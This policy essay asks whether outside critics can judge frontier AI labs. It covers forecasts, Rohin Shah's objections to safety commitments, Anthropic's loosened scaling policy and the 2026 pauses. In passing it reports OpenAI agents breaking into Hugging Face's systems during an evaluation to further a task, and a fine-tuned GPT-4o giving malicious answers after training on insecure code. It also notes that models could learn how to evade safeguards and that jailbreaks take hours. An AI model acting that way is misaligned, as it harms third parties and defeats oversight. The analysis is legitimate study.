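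Collins first used the term for his own ability to talk physics. From the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, ripples in space and time. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors with arms four kilometres long. Collins argued that Barish could not build the $100 million machines with confidence before doing more fundamental research on noise, which might drown out the signal. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype was already quiet enough, that arms a hundred times longer would make the instrument a hundred times more sensitive, and that the rest was engineering.

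Collins was not a physicist, but he could argue with the head of the project about a technical question. However, he took his arguments from a disaffected LIGO scientist, and Barish's confidence looks justified in hindsight, since LIGO made the first direct detection of gravitational waves in 2015. Interactional expertise let Collins take part in the dispute on reasonable terms, but it did not ensure that he was right.

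Collins and Evans also warn against using the term to justify someone's opinion without showing that the person has the expertise. They suspect that this expertise fades without regular contact with people who do the work. According to Shapira, Amodei had deep conversations with Yudkowsky and others from MIRI in 2014. The methods have changed a lot since then, and labs share less about them. When Kantrowitz asked why Claude is so good at writing code, Amodei said that Anthropic doesn't talk about it externally. A critic who knows the field mainly from published papers may understand current practice less well than they think.

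How much a critic's lack of experience building these systems matters depends on the claim. Anyone forecasting whether longer training tasks will give models long-term ambitions needs at least interactional expertise, which is the ability to discuss a field competently with its practitioners. Experience training models helps further.

Engineers have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. Estimating that a model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe takes technical skill, but the estimate doesn't settle whether to accept that chance in return for faster cures. The same is true of who should bear the burden of proof. Stewart objects that the AI industry demands definitive proof of danger before it will change course, when it should have to show that its project won't destroy the world. Amodei rejects the comparison with rolling dice, and told Kantrowitz that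 building AI is a "multi-step game", in which a lab tests each model more intensively than the last. His experience counts for more here, because whether those tests would give enough warning is a technical question.

Readers usually don't need technical expertise to judge whether a statement is honest. They can compare Jack Clark's account of the RAISE Act with the bill without knowing how to train a model. They do need some expertise when the disputed statement is itself technical, such as a company's claim that its tests show a model is harmless.

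### What the forecasts show

If building AI makes people better at predicting it, their dated forecasts should be more accurate. The table includes one former insider, Christiano. He had worked at OpenAI before he disagreed with Yudkowsky in 2021 about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (insider) | March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months, and may write nearly all of it in twelve | Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 |
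| Amodei (insider) | July 2025 | 20–25% chance that models stop improving within two years | Models have kept improving; the period ends in July 2027 |
| Christiano (former insider) | 2021 | Under 8% chance that AI wins Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 |
| Yudkowsky (outsider) | 2021 | Over 16% chance of the same event | As above |
| Amodei (insider) | January 2026 | AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners could be one to two years away | Still open |
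| Mowshowitz (outsider) | 2026 | Under 10% chance of such AI by the end of 2027 | Still open |

Amodei made the first forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Four months later he told Kantrowitz that Claude had written, or at least been involved in writing, most of Anthropic's new code. Being involved is a much weaker claim. The later figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which puts the share in the low single digits before February 2025. The change seems to have taken longer than he expected, even at a company with every reason to use its own model. But he was right that it would be enormous, and a forecast of little change would have been much further off.

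Amodei's expectations for his own company's sales, by contrast, were too low. He told Kantrowitz that revenue might be running at $4.5 billion a year, and that although it had grown tenfold annually, he always assumed growth would slow. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that the annual rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, about fourteen times as much. This seems to support his earlier claim that the spread of AI is harder to predict than the technology itself.

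The Olympiad forecasts are easier to compare because both men gave a probability for the same event. Longterm Wiki, a compiled reference site, marks Yudkowsky's forecast as correct, which is generous because he was prepared to go only a little above 16%. That was about twice the probability Christiano gave. Someone who had thought their two views of AI progress equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one, though one more event could easily reverse that.

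None of these forecasts is about whether AI will seek power, the question Amodei says outsiders get wrong. Shah's expectation that models would grab short-term reward comes closer, and METR's account of the Hugging Face attack fits it. Pessimists can answer that the agents broke into another company's systems because it helped with a task, and that the scenario Amodei doubts begins with this kind of behavior.

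The cases are also not a fair sample, because each one depends on a dated prediction that other people remembered, and people remember the bold ones. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* lists several forecasts by Yudkowsky that its author considers dramatic and overconfident, but the author admits to picking bad ones and says that a fuller review would reflect better on him. A similar list of Amodei's worst predictions would prove as little about builders in general.

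The most important forecasts may never be scored. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, written on behalf of their AI company, Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of telling stories that can't be falsified. If a prediction that everyone will die comes true, nobody will be left to learn from it, so pessimists need to say what they expect to see earlier. Amodei's statement that the odds are good has the same defect.

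Experienced builders also interpret the same evidence differently. Amodei thinks AI-written code has already started a feedback loop that may let AI build its successor without people in one to two years. Shah told Wiblin that he considers AI coding a tool, like the software that replaced drawing computer chips by hand, which sped up designers enormously without causing explosive growth. Both have spent years building these systems, so a reader needs more than the builders' experience to decide which of them to believe.

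### Technical work from outside the labs

Shah said that work by Redwood Research, an independent organization, was probably the external research most useful to Google DeepMind. Redwood's researchers have contributory expertise in AI safety even though they don't train frontier models. Working at a lab is therefore a poor test of expertise, though not every outside critic is an expert.

Outsiders can make important discoveries with the same access as ordinary customers. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues used a service that OpenAI sells to developers to train its GPT-4o model further on examples of insecure computer code. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. Researchers outside the frontier labs had found a good example of the strange generalization that Amodei says people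 who don't build AI underestimate.

Betley and colleagues could not fully explain the result. OpenAI researchers later traced the behaviour to patterns of activity inside the model, which customers cannot see. Stephen Casper and colleagues had argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only question a model and read its answers will miss things they could find by examining its inner workings. An outside team may know how to do that kind of research but be unable to do it on a frontier model without the lab's permission.

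## The objection that critics ask for safety practices labs cannot adopt

Even a critic with full access to a lab and years of experience could ask it for something it can't do. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, Rohin Shah made the fullest case that critics ask for the wrong things. The two discussed demands that labs build more safety into their models, test every model before release, let safety staff stop a launch, and make firm promises about the future.

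In its strongest form, Shah's argument is that a frontier model must balance so many requirements that its developers can change only a few things at a time, and they learn which changes are worth making as they go. An outsider who insists on a particular change, or specifies it years in advance, will probably divert effort from more useful work. The argument assumes that a lab has little capacity for extra safety work and that its staff are better than outsiders at deciding how to use it.

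### One model, a hundred requirements

Shah argues that labs have little room to add safety practices because a change to Gemini can easily upset something else, which sometimes forces his colleagues to leave out training examples meant to fix a problem. He said a safety check that runs after the model has written its answer would probably be ruled out because it makes users wait. A method that reads the model's internal workings and also changes the software around the model is much harder to introduce than a monitor that alerts staff, because it needs many teams to cooperate.

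Some requests avoid most of these difficulties. Shah considers training examples, measurements, tests and monitors fairly easy to adopt. He would find a set of training examples fairly compelling if it solved a real problem and improved one safety metric without worsening three others it might have harmed.

His claim is therefore about how many changes a lab can make at once, which the lab partly controls, since it can hire more engineers or release models less often. Shah said that DeepMind pays for a safety team it didn't need to have, which is some reason to think that indifference isn't what delays safety work. But he also said that companies keep their launch schedules as short as they can. A critic who asks for slower releases is asking for a change that would give labs room to make others.

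A lab may also have failed to do something because it never tried. Shah recalled that for a while people said it was impossible to defend a model against jailbreaks. At Google DeepMind, he said, "we hadn't even tried to stop the jailbreaks", because the company did not think its models were capable enough for misuse to be a serious worry. It has since started trying. The outsiders had mistaken the company's priorities for a limit of the technology, and insiders can make the same mistake when they say a lab can't do something.

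### Tests before a launch

Shah thinks critics put too much weight on pre-deployment evaluations of dangerous abilities. Once a company has a model, it wants to release it quickly, so testers who have to finish before the launch have a strong incentive to choose tests that are quick to run. They can ask for more time, but not an unlimited amount.

His alternative relies on AI improving fairly smoothly. A company sets its threshold well below the level of ability it thinks would be dangerous. If a model was under the threshold a month ago, and a month's progress could not plausibly use up the margin, the company can release the next model without waiting for new results. Google has worked this way since it first published its Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's RSP.

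Whether this is safe depends on how large the margin is compared with the speed of progress. Shah accepts that AI could one day speed up AI research enough to make abilities grow far faster from month to month, although he expects growth to stay smooth relative to the computing power and labour that go into it. A month-old test would then be much less useful. He also makes an exception for a model's inclination to misbehave, which small changes late in training can alter sharply. If a company's case for safety depends on the model not being malicious, he thinks the company has to test that model before release.

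A test tied to the public launch also does little to address the risk from misaligned models inside the company, where Shah thinks they are more dangerous. The Hugging Face attack supports his view, since OpenAI's agents carried it out during an evaluation. A critic can accept this point and ask for checks before internal use as well.

Critics also want to see the results of safety tests. Wiblin raised Zvi Mowshowitz's complaints about the safety report that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro, including that Google had relied heavily on a test of hacking ability without giving any numbers. Shah replied that the test was reliable enough to rule out a dangerous level of ability but was still changing, so Google would have had to explain in its next report why the old numbers were not comparable. Wiblin said that a cynic would find this awfully convenient. Shah would rather publish academic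 papers about tests once they are stable, and he doubts that many readers want the details. When policy staff tell him they want them, he asks whether they have read the paper that already contains the details, and they have usually never heard of it.

Mowshowitz also suspected that Google's standard for what counts as dangerous rises as its models improve. Shah said that each model shows staff where the real dangers might lie, so they write better tests. He conceded that outsiders can't easily tell this apart from a shifting standard. This weakens his case against publishing more, because outsiders who can't tell the difference have a good reason to ask for the numbers.

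### A veto for safety staff

Wiblin's audience asked most often whether Shah's team could veto the training or release of a dangerous model. It can't, because its role is advisory. Shah objected to the question because it treats the team and the company as adversaries, and he doesn't think a company works well if its safety staff need hard power over everyone else.

Shah did not say that a veto was impossible, and a company can choose at any time to give its head of safety the power to block a launch. There may be good reasons not to, such as the risk that colleagues might speak less freely to someone who can cancel their work. But these are reasons to prefer one way of running a company over another, and outsiders who trust the leadership less than Shah does can reasonably prefer a different one.

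Anthropic has already given people outside its management a limited power of this kind. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally decide whether the case for a model is good enough. If that case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

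### Why Shah does not want promises

Shah uses "commitment" to mean a statement that a company will take some action in the future and won't change its mind. He gives two reasons against asking for commitments.

First, the best action changes. Two or three years before the interview, many researchers wanted labs to put more writing about alignment into the text that models first train on, so that the models could later help with alignment research. Opinion has since reversed, because researchers worry that a model could learn from such text how to play a malicious AI, or what safeguards its makers plan to use and how to evade them. A lab that had promised to include this text would now be committed to a practice that researchers think could make its models less safe.

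The second reason is that promises don't work, because a company can get out of them. Shah's example was the RSP, which Anthropic worded strongly at first and more weakly in later versions. He approves of the weakening and thinks the strong language was the mistake. He prefers Google's first framework, which critics called unambitious because it avoided the word "commit". He finds Google's statements easier to trust than Anthropic's or OpenAI's because he considers Google so "paranoid" about what it says.

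These two reasons are in tension, because an outdated promise does little damage if the company can drop it whenever it likes. Shah could say that a promise binds a company enough to waste effort but too weakly to protect anyone, though he would need evidence for that.

Wiblin gave several reasons for wanting promises anyway. A company can use a promise to protect itself against a future temptation to do the wrong thing. It can also tell its rivals what it will do, which may make them less inclined to race. Outsiders, meanwhile, need something definite to campaign for. They can't hold a lab to "doing the right thing, whatever that turns out to be", so they pick the actions that seem most likely to be useful. Wiblin pointed out that Shah trusts himself and his colleagues to act reasonably when the time comes, while outsiders either don't trust them or can't tell whether they should.

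Shah's main answer was that third-party evaluators can do this job better than a rule, because they can change their minds as the evidence changes. He thinks a company that wants to get around a rule always will, unless the rule is so strict that it is hugely burdensome. Wiblin then suggested broader promises, such as giving access to any evaluator who meets reasonable requirements. Shah thought these were better and that some might be obviously good, though he could imagine versions that would leak dangerous information.

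Shah did not directly answer Wiblin's point about rivals, but he came close to agreeing with it later in the interview. When Wiblin asked whether Google could limit how much reasoning its models do out of sight, Shah said an industry standard would be more stable than a rule one company adopts alone.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the RSP in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for the research organization GovAI. Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more dangerous. It would pause if it could not put the next set of safeguards in place in time, but the wording later changed in Anthropic's favour.

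| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever it lacked the safeguards for the next level | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Whenever it lacked adequate safeguards | A rival has passed a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | With its most capable models, if it has a clear lead or if all its close rivals can make a strong case that their own models are safe | No promise to pause in other circumstances |

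Version 2.0 also extended the time that training improvements could build up before a full reassessment from three months to six. By July 2026 the company had reached Version 3.4.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in its announcement of version 3.0. First, the danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, the federal government had made little progress on AI safety. Third, the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which describes security against the most capable state hackers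 as "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic, was more specific in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would need protection from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He did not think either would be good for Anthropic or the world. He also thought the old policy distorted the company's judgement, because concluding that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger consequences nobody wanted.

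This explains why Anthropic could not build the safeguards, but the company had promised to build them or pause, and it could have paused. Its decision not to was a judgement that pausing would do more harm than good, rather than a technical necessity. That judgement may be right, and the next section examines the argument about rivals on which it rests.

Critics mostly complained about what Anthropic had let people believe. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, one said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was a binding commitment and that he should hold the company to its thresholds. Another said that people had based career decisions on the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that he had written about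 escape clauses from the start. He admitted that he wished the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

Anthropic's account of its old policy supports the critics. In version 3.0, the company wrote that it had previously committed to reducing risks to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Some readers had taken the promise as unconditional and missed a clause that Williams and Freund found in a footnote, but their reading was close to how Anthropic now describes the promise.

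The same critic had warned Anthropic's staff for years that they could not secure their systems against state-backed hackers, and that the company would change the requirement before having to meet it. By his account, nearly all of them dismissed this, and many told him he must be bad at thinking about cybersecurity and should defer to the company's head of security. If he is right about those conversations, he recognized a limit on what the lab could do that its own staff missed. One case can't show that outsiders are generally better judges of feasibility, but it weakens the assumption that lab staff always are.

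### Whether the promise achieved anything

Shah's claim that promises don't work is too strong, given what happened at Anthropic. Karnofsky believes that the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons without something very like the RSP. Staff had to build classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. They also had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who should be exempt, and get the companies that resell Claude to apply the same protections. Shah describes this kind of change as hard because it needs cooperation from many busy teams with other priorities. The policy gave those teams a common goal, and Anthropic switched on this level of protection in May 2025.

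The critic who had warned about security doubted that the result would help much. He estimated that someone could jailbreak almost any model with about ten hours' work, a small delay for anyone seriously trying to build a biological weapon. He said he had spent only about five hours on the question and might be wrong. The promise still changed what the company did, though perhaps not by enough to stop a determined attacker.

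It also took time to undo. Karnofsky began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025, a year before it came out, and he rejects the suggestion that Anthropic could revise the policy at any moment. He has concluded that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Resisting jailbreaks met that test, but stopping state-backed hackers did not.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments. He still thought it showed more integrity to break them openly than to break them silently later. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but warmed to it, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They value the public list of safety goals and the risk reports that Anthropic offered in exchange. The reports come out every three to six months and cover its models, including some that it uses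 only internally. But Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

### The case for laws

Shah concludes from one company's dropped promise that outsiders should stop asking for promises, while many critics conclude from the same case that outsiders should ask for laws. Both conclusions are reasonable, because a company can drop its own promise but can't repeal a law. Karnofsky, who defended the change from inside Anthropic, agreed that "we can't leave this up to the companies".

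Shah's other reason, that the best action changes, counts against laws as much as promises, and perhaps more, since legislatures are slower than companies to correct a mistake. If a law had required labs to train models on alignment research, they would now have to choose between breaking it and doing something they think is dangerous. This is a good argument against laws that prescribe methods, but a much weaker one against a law that requires a company to show that its model is acceptably safe and lets it choose how.

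Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry take this second form. Anthropic proposes that developers make a strong argument for the safety of their most dangerous models, and that third parties decide whether the argument is good enough. Karnofsky compares this to how the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following all of these recommendations on its own. Williams and Freund conclude that, if Anthropic believes this, it should push much harder for regulation, and they think its efforts so far fall short of what its own reasoning implies.

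Voluntary practices are useful even to people who want laws. Karnofsky has observed in policy discussions that lawmakers care enormously about whether a safety measure is feasible and find it much easier to require what companies already do. When one lab adopts a practice, even without promising to continue it, other labs have a harder time calling it impossible.

### What "cannot" means

Insiders use "cannot" for demands that are impossible, demands that are burdensome, and sometimes demands they just don't like. If RAND is right, a lab acting alone cannot secure itself against the best state hackers. A lab can delay a launch to run longer tests, but it loses time and perhaps sales. It can also pause for a long period, but it would lose far more. An insider who objects to a delay or a pause should give the critic an estimate of what the lab would lose and explain why the benefit is smaller.

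Other demands place little burden on a lab and mainly reduce its freedom. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise a minimum level of staffing or spending for its safety goals, or require its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. They consider such steps relatively undemanding. Giving safety staff a veto would also place little burden on a lab, at least until they used it.

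Shah divides the community's requests into those that matter for actual safety and those that ask a company to "pay costs to signal allegiance" to people worried about extinction. He openly refuses the second kind, though he could meet them. He imagines a company that advertises 1,000 hours of safety work on a model when its staff spent that time collecting results and ignoring them. He fears that rewarding such displays makes companies less candid, because staff have to say what will please their critics rather than what they think matters.

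Wiblin defended the people who make these requests, saying that many of them accept that today's models are safe enough to sell. They ask for detailed reports now because they have no other way to predict how a company will behave when a model is really dangerous. Shah replied that outsiders can judge companies on things that do matter, such as whether they run tests for misuse, tell governments the results, and plan for future problems. This is a good answer to someone who counts hours, but a weaker one to Mowshowitz, who wanted the results of a test that Google itself had relied on to decide that Gemini was safe.

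### Demands that have become law

Some of what critics asked for is no longer up to the labs. In the announcement explaining why it was loosening the RSP, Anthropic noted that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act had started to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Labs can clearly write such frameworks, and several had them before any law required it, so these requirements are little evidence of whether labs could meet the demands that insiders call impossible.

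Illinois went further with SB 315, which makes audits a legal duty. Insiders had given practical reasons for being slow to promise outside review. As recently as version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that there were "no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing its risk reports, and it required an outside review only when a report covered an extremely capable model and left out important information. Williams and Freund replied that a company could help such organizations form by promising to use them. A legal duty gives auditors a more dependable source of work than a promise. It is still difficult to find people who are competent, independent and able to keep secrets, but a lab can no longer use that as a reason to wait.

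The EU comes closest to requiring the kind of pause that Anthropic gave up. Karnofsky wrote that no regulation had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause in certain circumstances. A commenter on his post asked how such regulation would differ from Measure 4.2 of the EU code, under which a company will go ahead with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable.

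One difference is that the company makes that determination, using a framework it wrote. If the law only requires a company to follow its own policy, the company can loosen its obligations by loosening the policy. The commenter thought Anthropic was the first company to change its policy so that following it no longer meant being bound by commitments. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so finding out what it has to do requires reading that document alongside the RSP.

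The other difference has narrowed since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include Claude, Gemini and the models behind ChatGPT. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, ask the company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The main test of these powers will come when a lab judges a model's risks acceptable and the Commission disagrees, because the lab won't be able to end that dispute by revising its own policy.

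## The objection that asking labs to stop is unrealistic

Marchers in London and San Francisco want frontier development to stop, which is far more than a regulator asks when it orders a company to withdraw one model. Lab executives tend to answer that this cannot happen. They argue that if one lab stopped, less careful rivals would take the lead, and that nobody could make all the labs stop at once. In their view, a careful lab would therefore make the world more dangerous by stopping.

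How good this answer is depends on who would stop and for how long. Critics have made at least four different demands:

- Permanent exit: one lab gives up building frontier models for good.
- Temporary pause: one lab stops after a warning sign and resumes once it has dealt with the problem.
- Joint slowdown: several labs go slower together.
- Enforced halt: governments forbid further development and check that companies obey.

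Most pause campaigners want an enforced halt, so telling them that no lab can afford to stop alone leaves their demand untouched.

### Why Amodei called a pause impossible

On 6 August 2025 Dario Amodei told the podcast host John Collison that he did not advocate pausing AI at all, because a pause was "just not possible". He said that America's adversaries would go on building it, and that proposing even a slight slowdown set "many trillions of dollars of capital" against him. A week earlier he had told Alex Kantrowitz that he would want to slow down a lot if models kept advancing while alignment techniques did not improve. The two statements are consistent only if he meant that a single lab could slow down even though the world as a whole could not.

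Amodei went further in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, calling stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the method for building powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. He argued that even if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he saw no way to convince them to stop without some means of enforcement.

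The argument about rivals is strongest against a permanent exit, which would give up a lab's whole lead. A pause of a few weeks would give up only a few weeks of it. If American labs slowed down together, the argument would apply only to Chinese labs, and its strength would depend on how far behind they are. Against an enforced halt that includes China, the argument is a prediction that China would refuse to sign or would cheat. That prediction may be a good one, but it isn't a reason not to try.

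The argument about capital explains why politicians and executives hesitate, but it doesn't show that a lab can't pause. A reader of Joe Carlsmith's announcement asked whether investors would replace Amodei if he dropped out of the race. The same reader understood the Long-Term Benefit Trust to control three of Anthropic's five board seats as of November 2024. With that board, investors alone could not have dismissed him, though a large majority of shareholders might have been able to change the trust first. Investors could also have refused to pay for the next training run, a threat that grows the longer a pause lasts.

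Amodei's January essay also argued that much stronger government action should wait for better evidence of imminent, concrete danger than existed at the time, and for enough detail about the danger to write sensible rules. He thought there was a decent chance that such action would eventually be justified, but warned that acting sooner would cause a backlash. This is a reason to wait before enforcing a halt, but not to reject a pause that starts with a warning sign, because such a pause already waits for evidence.

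Even in January he allowed for what he called a "slight moderation" in speed. He argued that democracies could deny China advanced chips, gain a lead of a few years, and use some of that time to build more carefully. He disagreed with the campaigners about how much to slow down and whether China would ever join in.

### Stopping alone, worked as a game

Carlsmith concedes much more to the campaigners than Amodei does. He wrote in 2025 that medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, and that the only viable excuse for trying is that someone else may build it anyway. He admits that people also misuse this excuse when they really want to be involved. In principle, he sees a clear remedy, which is to restrain AI capabilities until people know far better how to build superintelligence safely. But he doesn't conclude that Anthropic should close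 while others carry on.

The table below shows his reasoning for a case in which a cautious lab and a rival must each choose whether to pause or race. Each cell ranks the outcome from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), first for the cautious lab and then for the rival.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious lab pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Cautious lab races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab prefers to race whatever the other does, but both would rather both pause than both race.

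Now suppose the rival reciprocates by doing whatever the cautious lab does. The cautious lab then gets 3 if both pause and 2 if both race, so it should pause.

If the rival will race no matter what, the cautious lab gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. Carlsmith has this case in mind. He thinks the stated beliefs and intentions of some companies, including some that might join the race, suggest they would keep racing even if everyone else agreed to stop. He also considers an argument for restraint based on theories of rational choice that tell people to adopt the policy they would want everyone who reasons like them to adopt. He replies that a rival determined to race doesn't reason like the cautious lab, so it wouldn't match the lab's restraint.

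A real lab doesn't know which kind of rival it faces. Let *p* be the probability that the rival reciprocates, and treat the ranks as amounts. Pausing is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and racing is worth 2, so the lab should pause if *p* is above one half. But this threshold depends on how bad a race is. If racing is nearly as bad as being left behind, and is worth 1.2, the lab should pause if *p* is above 10%. If racing is worth less than 1, the lab should pause even if the rival is certain not to.

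Much of the dispute between Carlsmith and critics such as Holly Elmore is about that last number. He writes that he feels worse when he imagines today's AI industry without Anthropic, so in effect he prefers a race with Anthropic to a race without it. Critics who think Anthropic mainly makes the race faster would prefer the race without it, and they would not accept a rival's refusal to stop as a reason for Anthropic to continue.

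Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions how bad it would be to be left behind. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei hasn't adequately supported his claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that a country would still control an AI powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant. If being second is less terrible than Amodei believes, a unilateral pause is less risky.

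Enforcement instead changes the rival's payoffs. If racing brings a penalty worth more than one point, even a rival that only wants to win does better by pausing, whatever the cautious lab does. Carlsmith's argument against stopping alone is therefore also an argument for making everyone stop, as he says. He adds that Anthropic may reach a point where it should drop out of the race without waiting for others and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it shares freely, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so.

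### What the labs did in 2026

More than 1,100 lab employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter of 28 July 2026. On 18 August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. The next day Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described the frontier as "sort of paused" and compared it to a motor race behind a safety car. The big difference, he noted, was that the labs had no formal agreement to slow down.

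On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He added that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training. He hoped to gain a year or two before models reached critical levels of ability.

OpenAI paused again later that month, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It has since said that the pause hurt its competitive position, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026).

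Anthropic followed on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that it delayed pre-training its next model, the long and expensive first stage of training, until at least January. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company used the time to move staff into security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues. It also reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic also introduced a waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to help build better ones.

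| Step | Length | What it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks | One kind of training for its latest models |
| Anthropic's delay | At least six weeks | Pre-training of its next model |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days per frontier model | Use of that model in research to make later ones more capable |
| Waiting period Amodei proposes for US law | 60–90 days per model | The same use, at every frontier lab |

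One company can therefore pause, at least for weeks. Investors did not obviously punish the pause, though the argument about capital might have led one to expect them to flee. Anthropic had been a public company for only eleven days, and its shares rose on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors approved.

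These pauses are small compared with what Amodei says he wants. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says that slowing down a little isn't enough and the driver has to stop. He supposes that once AI starts improving itself in earnest, it will take six more generations of Claude to reach the levels that worry him. Six pauses of 14 days would total 84 days, and six of 60 to 90 days would total twelve to eighteen months, roughly the lower half of the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. Even the longer delay is an upper limit, because researchers can keep improving models without the newest one. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that smaller research projects have similarly continued during Anthropic's delay, and that Amodei expects them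 to recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it.

Outsiders also have little way to check that a pause happened. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic had already told prospective investors about the delay in a filing of 26 October. The writer believes the delay is real, because lying in such a filing is legally risky. Meanwhile the company went on selling new models, including two it released on 9 November. An evaluator working inside Anthropic could check the dates, so this complaint will lose force if the evaluators the company has begun to admit are free to publish what they find.

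No frontier lab has tried a permanent exit, but both leading companies now say they would consider something like it. OpenAI said on 30 November that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it at the cost of human control over the future. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He put this in parentheses and did not say what evidence would convince the company. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that signs of such a situation might be sudden and hard to spot, which makes it more important to decide in advance what they would look like.

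### Slowing down together

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. That was faster than his January essay would have suggested. Altman said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks.

Endorsing a slowdown is easy, and the leaders did not all mean the same thing by it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose to keep new capabilities from the public. A rival that did this would appear to reciprocate while continuing its research in private. Delaying releases may reduce misuse, but it does not address the risk of models misbehaving inside the company.

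Antitrust law is also an obstacle, because competitors who agree to produce less can break it. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support, and UA.News says that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposals would protect large companies from newcomers, who can't afford heavy regulation.

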